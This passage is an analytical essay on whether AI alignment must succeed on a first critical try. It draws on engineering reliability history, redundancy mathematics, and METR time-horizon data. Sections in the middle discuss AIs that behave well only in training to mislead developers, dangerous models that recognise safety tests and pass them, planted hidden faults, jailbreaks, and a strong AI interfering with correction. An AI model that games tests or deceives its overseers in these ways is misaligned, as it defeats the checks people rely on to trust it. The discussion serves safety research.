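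Developers could also make each try less critical. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes that they give top priority to safeguards for catching and correcting a misaligned model, like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Kokotajlo similarly suggests monitoring, layers of redundancy and incentives for AIs to cooperate. Adler objects that the safeguards must then work the first time it matters, but is torn about this and thinks it should be possible to add some robustness. Viking 1 partly supports the objection, since its engineers lost their only channel for corrections. But several safeguards that fail for different reasons would be harder to lose together.

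### Learning something and learning enough

The best-known reply to Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he says Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before then.

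Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot in advance. They can build small-scale examples of alignment failures, try to understand what happens inside models, and study deception, including the possibility that an AI will behave well only to mislead its developers. He also sees no need for a drastic jump from low to high intelligence. Developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase, and the AIs at each stage can help with alignment research before much more dangerous ones exist.

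However, Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it in time. He wrote in 2022 that no current plan was very likely to work without much iteration, and that some of the most important questions would require careful reasoning instead of feedback from failures. He also thinks that, at some level of capability, AIs with many different motives would perform well in training, because doing so would help them keep their influence. If so, good behaviour in training is weak evidence of an AI's motives.

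Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, also disputes Yudkowsky's view of weaker AIs. Commenting on the 2026 essay, Marks accepted that there will be critical tries, and said that each level of AI capability carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe. But Marks thinks preparation with weaker AIs can substantially change that probability. This includes experimenting on them, using them to do alignment research, and strengthening the world's defences. How much it helps depends on how long developers have with the weaker AIs, how well they use the time, and how closely those AIs resemble the later ones. Marks gives no figure, but argues that a forecast would be substantially worse if it ignored this work.

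Defenders of Yudkowsky answered that people can learn something without learning enough. One compared the dispute to a conversation between two painters. Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent this month, and Bob accuses her of downplaying how income helps people pay rent. Bob is right that income helps, but he hasn't said whether they will have enough. Similarly, NASA learned a great deal before it launched Mars Observer but still lost the spacecraft.

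The rejoinder is logically right, but it applies to both sides. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the real disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker AIs will transfer to the critical case. Yudkowsky's examples can't settle this because they don't measure how much will transfer for AI. Extensive knowledge was not enough for Mars Observer but was enough for the Parker Solar Probe. *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* treats how rarely software works on its first test as strong evidence against success. This has the same weakness, since programmers normally run the first test before they have done much to find faults.

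Gradual progress helps only if earlier stages reveal the fault. Byrnes gives the example of someone who worries that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and so tests one at a tenth of the planned power, then two tenths, and so on. If ignition starts only above some threshold, the small tests provide no warning. By contrast, engineers who gradually increase the load on a bridge can see it bend before it breaks. Christiano's hopes require alignment failures to show similar early signs. Developers will get a warning if weak AIs deceive people clumsily before strong ones do so well, but not if AIs start to deceive people only once they are good at it.

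### What high-reliability engineers do

Engineers do sometimes have to make a new device work the first time. Byrnes spent 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where colleagues worked on such devices, including guidance systems for nuclear missiles launched from submarines. He was not one of the specialists, but saw how they worked, and describes their methods roughly as follows:

1. They establish exactly what the device must do in every situation that matters, and what temperatures, vibrations, loads and attacks it must withstand.
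2. They build models that predict the performance of the whole device from the properties of its parts. The models allow for component failures, so the design usually includes spare capacity and backups.
3. They compare these models with detailed simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce many measurements instead of just a pass or fail, so that a mismatch can reveal something the models left out.
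4. They run realistic full-scale tests wherever they can, and again compare the measurements with their predictions.
5. They build the device with meticulous checks at every stage, and investigate faults and near misses. This takes people who care about the work even when nobody is watching.

These methods depend on a specification, because engineers can't show that a device works until they decide what counts as working. They also depend on a deep understanding of the device. Suppose a sensor passes every heat test on Earth. If the engineers know how heat affects each part, they can calculate what will happen near the sun, and each test checks the calculation. Without this knowledge, they know only that the sensor survived those tests.

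Byrnes argues that developers lack both the specification and the understanding they would need for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work a person can. His example is an AGI that founds and runs a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos ran Amazon. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have written down how to run a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented it yet. An AGI would likewise be valuable because it could do things its owners could not specify in advance.

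Byrnes argues that developers can't solve the problem just by specifying what an AGI must not do, such as break the law, because a clever AI would find loopholes in any literal list of prohibitions. He adds that if the AI instead followed the spirit of the list, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages, and nobody knows how to guarantee either. A commenter on his post offered a more practical approach from industrial safety, in which engineers specify the unwanted outcomes and the conditions that could lead to them. To keep a device from being struck by lightning, for instance, an engineer would treat being outside in a thunderstorm as a condition to prevent. Designers then don't have to specify everything the device should do, but they still need to understand which conditions are dangerous.

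Another commenter observed that AI companies already write long specifications of how their current AIs should behave, for example when someone asks for medical advice or for help making a biological weapon. These documents make the engineers' first step seem more feasible than Byrnes suggests. The second step is still missing, because nobody has a model of how the AI works that can predict whether it will follow the specification in a new situation.

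Another critic proposed aiming for very high success rates on narrow tasks, such as getting a model to resist certain kinds of hacks 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replied that this confuses reliability, which is how often a system does its task under the conditions it was tested in, with robustness, which is how well it keeps working when conditions change. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour, but only 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. Byrnes thinks that language models can be very reliable but are not very robust. He noted in early 2026 that, after years of work, nobody had made one that users could not jailbreak, meaning trick into ignoring its restrictions.

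Byrnes still wants AI developers to adopt the engineers' methods eventually, perhaps by specifying an AI's motives instead of its actions, but admits to not knowing how. Those methods also rely on a record of past failures. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, lists statistics and the investigation of incidents and near misses among reliability engineering's methods. AI developers can record near misses, but nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone.

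### What would settle how much transfers

The likelihood ratio from the strongest form of the argument gives "how much transfers" a precise meaning. For an AI that has passed its safety tests, it is

likelihood ratio = P(passes the tests | would be safe in real use) / P(passes the tests | would be dangerous in real use)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of safe AIs and 10% of dangerous ones pass a safety test. Safe AIs are then nine times as likely to pass, so a pass raises even odds of safety to 9 to 1. If the dangerous AIs can recognise tests and behave well in them, so that 90% of them pass too, passing provides no evidence of safety. Adding more tests of the same kind would not help, because the same AIs would pass those as well.

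Researchers can estimate the denominator of this fraction by training models to have hidden faults and asking a separate team to find them. These experiments measure how well tests catch the faults researchers thought to plant, which may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Researchers would also need to know whether the models behave differently when they classify a situation as real.

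For a second measurement, developers could use weaker models to predict, before releasing a stronger one, how often each safeguard will fail, and then compare the prediction with the result. They could repeat this across larger gaps by predicting only from models several generations older. Errors that grew steadily with the gap would support Christiano's expectation of gradual change, while sudden large errors would suggest that AI has thresholds like the one in Byrnes's nuclear example. Training runs already provide some of this evidence.

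The third measurement is speed. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recast the historical cases as problems of control. On Mars Observer nobody could see the vapour building up, and in 1940 French commanders misjudged how fast the Germans could advance and how fast their own side could respond. Measuring speed for AI means comparing the time people need to notice and correct a failure with the time it takes to become irreversible. Developers can rehearse noticing and correcting failures with weaker AIs, though a stronger one might act faster or interfere with the correction.

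None of these measurements can cover the critical try itself. Missile defence software raised a similar problem in the 1980s, because nobody could test it against a real nuclear attack. There are also too few generations for statistics alone to be reassuring. If safeguards carried over successfully across 20 generations in a row, and each step were an independent and equally difficult trial, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate per step was below about 14%. Showing that it was below 2% would take about 150 consecutive successes. Developers who want more confidence before a critical try will need to understand why their safeguards work and be able to predict when they would stop working.

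## Whether unreliable parts make an unreliable whole

Premise 2 holds that complex systems are harder to get right than simple ones, and people often defend it with arithmetic. Suppose a machine has n parts, all of which must work, and each works with probability p. Multiplying these probabilities together, as Cross and Vesely did for the elements of a new rocket, gives

P(machine works) = p^n

For 100 parts that are each 99% reliable, this gives 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. For 1,000 such parts it gives about 1 in 23,000.

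The rule assumes that parts fail independently, that the machine has no spares and that nobody repairs it while it runs. If parts tend to fail together, the rule is too pessimistic. For example, if a single cause decided whether all 100 parts work, the machine would work 99% of the time. The rule would also be too pessimistic for two critical tries that depend on the same flaw.

The result also depends heavily on p, the reliability of each part. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that a 100-part machine works from 37% to 90%. Two forecasts from the early history of computing were wrong about points like these.

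### ENIAC's vacuum tubes

In 1945, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. It contained almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, glass devices that switched electric currents and burned out much like light bulbs. A television set needed only about 30 tubes, and an electronic organ needed 160.

According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Proof that large vacuum-tube devices would work*, everyone knew that a machine with more tubes would break down sooner, so nobody tried to build one with hundreds or thousands. British codebreakers did build such machines, called Colossus, but kept them secret for decades. RCA, the leading tube maker, supplied tubes for ENIAC but declined to join the project. Other doubters are mostly anonymous. Many sceptics, according to an account from Calvin University, thought ENIAC would never run, or would soon stop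 because so many tubes burned out.

They presumably reasoned as follows. If each part lasts L hours on average and fails at a steady rate, a machine that needs all n parts stops every L/n hours on average. If a tube lasts 3,000 hours on average, a machine with 18,000 tubes would run for only ten minutes between failures, which is hardly long enough to find the dead tube.

In practice, ENIAC lost about one tube every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum. By the same formula, that corresponds to an average life of 50 to 100 years per tube. No tube would have lasted that long, but a tube in mid-life was extremely unlikely to fail in any given hour. The multiplication rule was therefore sound, but the sceptics were wrong to assume that ENIAC's tubes would fail as often as ordinary ones.

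J. Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, designed the machine so that its vacuum tubes would fail less often. The University of Pennsylvania's *J. Presper Eckert* explains that tubes usually fail either early or late in life, so Eckert used only tubes that had already run long enough to get past the early failures. He also ran the circuits at about a quarter of the tubes' normal voltage, which kept them cooler.

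Repair helped too. Eckert built the machine from units that technicians could swap, and with practice they learned to fix a fault in 15 minutes. At one fault a day, repairs would take about 1% of the machine's time.

### The yields of integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on a single piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments, who built the first working one in 1958, later recalled being surprised by the opposition to it. According to the Linda Hall Library, only about half a dozen people saw its potential, while many critics thought nobody could make them in bulk or at a reasonable price. Jack Morton, who led semiconductor development at Bell Labs, was a prominent skeptic of putting large numbers of components on one chip.

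The critics' main technical argument concerned yield, the share of manufactured items that work. According to an early assessment of miniaturised circuits, reprinted by Salem Press, the overall yield was often low even if each manufacturing operation had a high yield, because there were so many operations. For example, if 90% of transistors worked, only 12% of circuits with 20 transistors would work, and about 1 in 38,000 of those with 100.

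But most defects on a chip come from dust and flaws in the silicon, which strike a given area at a given rate however many components it holds. If defects fall at random, with D of them per square centimetre on average, a chip with an area of A square centimetres escapes them all with probability

yield = e^(−A × D)

A chip of a quarter of a square centimetre has a yield of 78% if there is one defect per square centimetre. If engineers halve the width and length of every component, four times as many fit on the chip. The yield stays at 78% if the density of harmful defects doesn't change, whereas the multiplication rule would give 0.78^4, or 37%. Defects also tend to cluster, so they ruin fewer chips than they would if spread evenly.

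Manufacturers could tolerate even a poor yield, because they could test the chips and throw away the bad ones. Opinion of integrated circuits changed when the Apollo and Minuteman missile programmes adopted them, which suggested to manufacturers that the circuits might be very reliable.

Discarding bad copies helps only when the design is good. If the design contains a mistake, every chip made from it has the same fault, and the company needs a respin. The chip industry's solution to low yields has therefore not solved the separate problem of low first-silicon success.

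### Reliable machines from bad parts

Eckert made the parts better. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a designer could do if the parts stayed unreliable. His answer was redundancy, meaning more copies of each part than the machine strictly needs.

The simplest version uses three copies and a majority vote. Let p now stand for the probability that one copy fails. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³. Together these come to

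P(vote fails) = 3p² − 2p³

If three copies of a part each fail independently with probability 0.01, a majority vote among them fails with probability of about 0.0003, less than a thirtieth of the rate for a single part. A machine that needs 100 such trios works 97% of the time, compared with 37% if it uses single parts. If each copy fails more than half the time, voting makes failure more likely.

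The device that counts the votes may also be unreliable. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³), which is never less than ε if ε is below one half. Von Neumann dealt with this by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires, often thousands, and repeatedly restoring the majority value across the bundle, so that no single voter decided the outcome. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the result in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*: with enough redundancy, the designer can push the probability of error towards zero.

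The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) notes that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism, and that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it. The components must also be fairly reliable to begin with, or errors enter faster than voting removes them. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of neural networks, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because they required neurons better than he could expect in real brains.

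Shared causes of failure do more damage to a voting machine than a high failure rate does. Suppose each copy still fails 1% of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables all three copies at once, such as a power cut. The vote then fails with probability

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² ≈ 0.0012

This is about four times the earlier figure. Adding copies would never bring it below 0.001, because the power cut would disable them too.

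A design error is the clearest example of a shared cause of failure, because every copy of a part has it. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical guidance units so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, which could not handle a number that was too large, so they shut down within a tenth of a second of each other and the rocket broke up.

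Using different designs for redundant parts improves reliability, but less than the formula suggests. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, all written separately by students at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

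Premise 2 doesn't always hold, since engineers can make a large machine more reliable than any of its parts. But von Neumann's method protects best against random faults in correctly designed parts. New rockets tend to fail for other reasons, chiefly design and assembly mistakes, and a second copy often has the same flaw.

### Quantum error correction

The same dispute arose again over quantum computers, where the problem is harder. Their basic units, qubits, can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and slight outside disturbances spoil these combinations. If each operation fails once in 1,000 times, a calculation of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and useful calculations may need billions of operations.

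In the 1990s there were good reasons to think von Neumann's remedy would not work for quantum computers. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so a designer can't keep three copies of it. Measuring a qubit to see whether it is still correct destroys the combination of 0 and 1 it holds. A qubit can also drift by any small amount, whereas an ordinary bit is either right or wrong. In *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* (1996), Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond doubted that large machines could overcome such disturbances. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that papers on quantum computing carry a warning that the scheme probably would not work.

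Peter Shor had already found a way around these obstacles in 1995. His code spreads the state of one qubit over nine without copying it, and the machine measures only whether certain qubits agree. The results show where an error has occurred but reveal nothing about the stored state. The measurement also turns a small drift into either no error or a complete one, which the machine can reverse.

Several groups then proved the threshold theorem. It says that if the error rate per operation is below a fixed threshold, and errors are not too strongly correlated, a quantum computer can run for as long as its users like with only a modest increase in size. Suppose, for illustration, that one layer of error correction turns an error rate of p into 100p². Starting from 0.001, successive layers give

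0.001 → 0.0001 → 0.000001 → 0.0000000001

If the error rate starts at 0.02, the same layers raise it to 0.04 and then 0.16. Each layer helps only when the error rate is below the threshold, which is 0.01 in this example, because above it the extra parts add more errors than they remove.

Later sceptics accepted the theorem but doubted its assumptions. The mathematician Gil Kalai argued that the noise in real devices would be correlated in ways that defeat the codes. Evidence since then counts against the strongest versions of this view. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's researchers stored one qubit's worth of information in three sizes of grid, the largest with 101 physical qubits. Each increase in size roughly halved the error rate. The information lasted 2.4 times as long as in the best single qubit on the chip.

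Some errors still had shared causes. In a simpler code that guarded against only one type of error, the Google team found that bursts of correlated errors, which occurred about once an hour, kept the error rate from falling below a certain level. Around the turn of 2026, *Nature* published work by Dolev Bluvstein and colleagues at Harvard that showed similar error suppression on quite different hardware, an array of up to 448 atoms.

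Redundancy still requires many extra parts. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a common form of encryption would take just under a million physical qubits, most of them needed only because qubits are unreliable. Engineers took almost 30 years to build qubits good enough for redundancy to work as the theory had correctly predicted.

### Errors that compound in language models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the multiplication rule to language models in 2023. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun let e stand for the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so that a text of n tokens is correct with probability

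P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 1,000-token answer has the same 1-in-23,000 chance as the 1,000-part machine. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed without a major redesign.

The formula is sound if e is the same for every token, but that assumption is doubtful. If the model can still notice and correct a mistake, the text has not left the set of correct answers, so e depends on how well the model recovers as well as on how often it makes mistakes. Since 2024, developers have trained models to write long passages of working before they answer. These models often revisit their own mistakes, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more working.

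In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every step, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates the ability to carry out a long procedure.

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps in a row. This is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A small improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

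The steps were not independent, though, because models became more likely to make a mistake when the conversation already contained earlier mistakes of their own. This happened with larger models too, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the problem. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They asked a fresh copy of a small language model for each move and showed it only the current position and the previous move, so earlier mistakes could not mislead it. They repeated each request until one answer had come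 up three more times than any other, and threw out answers that were suspiciously long or badly formatted.

Suppose a model gets one move in 500 wrong, always in the same way. Without voting, its chance of finishing the puzzle is about 1 in 10^912. With voting, the chance that the wrong answer wins on any given move is about (0.002/0.998)³, or 8 in a billion, and the chance of a wrong move anywhere in the puzzle is below 1%.

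The result refutes the claim that language models can't complete very long tasks. But it depended on an unusually convenient task. The researchers supplied a known strategy, every position has one correct next move, and a few lines of code can solve the puzzle. Voting also would not have corrected an error that most copies of the model shared.

### How success falls with the length of a task

Most work doesn't divide so neatly into steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, uses time horizons to measure how well models do longer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. The horizon reflects how hard the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them.

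The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that the multiplication rule could explain METR's results. Suppose an agent, meaning a model that acts step by step with tools, has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

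Here T50 is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times T50, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T50. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data.

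A constant failure rate fit people less well. In METR's data, their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. Ord put that prediction at 6.25%, which halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. People therefore exceeded the prediction by more than Ord suggested. They may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the data may have mixed strong and weak participants, with the strong ones producing most of the successes on long tasks.

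In 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate for AI agents as well. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had added one parameter, k, to the formula:

P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found a k of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. By this formula, an agent would succeed about 20% of the time on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% if its failure rate were constant. A person with the same horizon would succeed about 31% of the time.

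The correction raises the predicted success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, can do tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability (the uncertainty range is 5.3 to 66 hours). If the failure rate is constant, a 12-hour horizon implies that the model could do ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability. With k = 0.6, it could do only tasks of about 37 seconds that reliably. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain, although much useful work requires it.

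The failure rate can fall even if agents don't get better as they work. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, only about 1 task in 64 would produce six successes, and another 1 in 64 would produce six failures. Much of the difference in results must therefore come from the tasks. An agent that is still working after several hours has probably been given a task that suits it.

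William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another departure from the simple rule in results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model could therefore progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

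METR's newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original study. METR had to add longer tasks because its previous set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

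The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

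Horizons on everyday work seem to be far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam calculated that horizons at 80% success extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

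These ratios depend on the extrapolation, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. That could matter a lot, because if a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, no model could have an 80% horizon. But a gap this large is hard to dismiss, and it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do a week of office work unsupervised.

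### When errors can be caught

ENIAC's technicians could find a dead tube, chip makers can test each chip, and a quantum error-correcting code reveals which qubits disagree. In each case, an error can be detected before it spoils the result. How much more reliable AI agents can be than the multiplication rule predicts depends largely on whether their errors can be detected in time too.

Take the task with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time. Suppose a check after each step catches 95% of errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent repeats any step that fails the check. The chance that a wrong step gets through is

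(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0005

All 100 steps are then correct about 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the check. If the check caught only half of the errors, the figure would be about 60%. More repetition can't raise that figure, because the remaining errors are the ones the check misses. The calculation also assumes that each repeated attempt has a fresh chance of success, which was not true of the third of tasks on which GPT-5 always failed.

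Programming suits this method well. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, and each attempt usually takes little time. Much research does not, because it may take months to find out that a question was poorly chosen. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving, however. On test design, the newest reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

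When there is no direct way to check the work, developers can ask several models and compare their answers. This catches random slips, but models that learned from similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model are even more alike. If developers use one copy to supervise another, a flaw that both acquired in training can cause one to make an error and the other to miss it.

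## What theory can predict about machines not yet built

Premise 3 holds that engineers succeed by iteration, not by theory, and premise 4 that a forecast about an unbuilt system is theory without iteration. Both premises overlook the differences between three predictions that people make about such systems:

- Possibility: physical law permits a device that does the job.
- Performance: this particular design will work.
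- Timing: a working device will exist by a given date.

In disputes about AI, someone might predict that machines can be more intelligent than people, that one company's safeguards will hold, or that superintelligence will arrive by 2035. Evidence for one of these predictions may not support the others.

First-try failures matter most for predictions about how well a new machine will perform. Nearly half of new rocket designs have failed on their first flights, so anyone who feels certain that a particular new design will reach orbit on its first flight should be much less certain. The reduction in confidence proposed in the strongest form of the argument applies to predictions of this kind.

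The difficulty of first-try design bears less on timing, because a failed try usually delays a project without ending it. If every try has the same independent chance p of success, engineers need 1/p tries on average. At one try a year, that means two years if p is 50% and twenty years if it is 5%. Engineers also learn from failures, which shortens the wait. Other sources of delay can matter more. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) gives the example of the space shuttle, which was clearly possible, but forecasts of its cost were wrong by billions of dollars and forecasts of its first launch by several years. Physicists in the mid-1950s could likewise see that semiconductors made microcircuits possible, but not how manufacturers would make them.

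A failed first try is little evidence that a machine can't be built, since only one design has to work, and it can work on the tenth attempt. None of the 21 failed first launches in Day's count was evidence that rockets can't reach orbit. Failures start to count as evidence of impossibility when many different designs fail for the same reason, as perpetual motion machines have.

### Exploratory engineering

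Exploratory engineering means working out from known physical law what devices could exist, before anyone can build them. Vladimir_Nesov writes in the LessWrong wiki entry *Exploratory Engineering* that ordinary design leads to a product, whereas exploratory design leads to an understanding of what future factories could produce.

Drexler's model for this method is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its propellant:

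gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass before burning / mass after burning)

Reaching low Earth orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. With that fuel, a single-stage rocket must start out e^(9.4/4.4) ≈ 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up, so 88% of it must be propellant, leaving only 12% for the engines, tanks and cargo. If two stages each supply half the speed, propellant has to make up only about 66% of the mass at the start of each burn, which makes the rocket much easier to build.

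Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation could not predict which engine would work or when anyone would build it. He favoured hydrogen in 1903, but the rocket that launched the first satellite 54 years later burned kerosene. His conclusion that rockets could reach orbit was still correct because it did not depend on the choice of fuel.

Exploratory engineers also limit themselves to well-tested science. The web page *Theoretical Applied Science*, which uses another name for the method, excludes wormholes because the physics is too new. It also excludes breakthroughs in weather forecasting, which would require scientific discoveries that may never come.

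Exploratory engineers guard against errors with large safety margins. If a calculation shows that a part could bear ten times the load it needs to, the part would still be strong enough even if the calculation were wrong by a factor of five. A manufacturer would find such a strong part wasteful, but an exploratory engineer isn't trying to make the best product.

The freedom to choose a design also makes prediction easier. Drexler (1981) argued that designing a protein to fold in a planned way is much easier than predicting how a natural protein folds. A designer can avoid any protein whose behaviour is hard to calculate, while a scientist has to explain whatever nature provides.

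### Many designs and one shared flaw

Drexler applied the method to molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products by bringing reactive molecules together in exactly the right positions. *Engines of Creation* calls these machines assemblers. Living cells already contain molecular machines that perform a range of basic functions, and Drexler argued that engineers could combine parts with these functions into more complex machines, then later build tougher ones that don't depend on protein. Drexler answered the objection that heat would shake such machines too much by citing cells that copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, because they proofread the copy. *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler's technical book, analyses bearings, gears, motors and mechanical computers built at the molecular scale.

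Nobody needs all of these designs to work. If there are k alternatives, and each independently has a chance p of being workable, then

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each design independently has a 10% chance of working, any single design will probably fail. But the chance that at least one of 20 designs works is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and with 50 designs it is 99.5%. Someone can therefore doubt each proposed design and still be confident that the device is possible.

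The formula fails if the designs share a flaw. Suppose all of them rely on one assumption, which is false with probability s, and that each design works with probability q if the assumption is true. Then

P(at least one works) = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q)^k]

If s is 50% and q is 20%, each design still has a 10% chance overall. But 20 designs now give only a 49% chance that at least one works, and adding more designs can't raise it above 50%. If s is 90% and q is 100%, the designs all succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 10% however many there are. The power cut that disabled every copy in a voting machine limited the benefit of redundancy in the same way.

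### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, thought Drexler's assemblers had such a flaw. The magazine C&EN published their exchange of letters as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

Smalley argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that no proposed assembler had such fingers, and that assemblers, like enzymes, would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction.

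Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. The known ones work in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and biology doesn't produce steel or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Drexler answered that the proposed factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring chosen molecules together and keep them away from others they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or aim for a different product.

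In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually causes a reaction, but not the one the chemist wants. The reactions that would work reliably this way might make "a very, very short list". He argued that precise control would require something much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid around it.

Drexler relied on a large k, the freedom to try other reactions and other products. Smalley argued for a large s, since every alternative needed selective chemistry without a liquid. Experiments on such reactions could settle this dispute, but counting designs can't. A possibility argument is meant to apply before anyone has a working strategy, so Smalley was also wrong to treat Drexler's failure to provide one as a tacit admission that the idea could not work.

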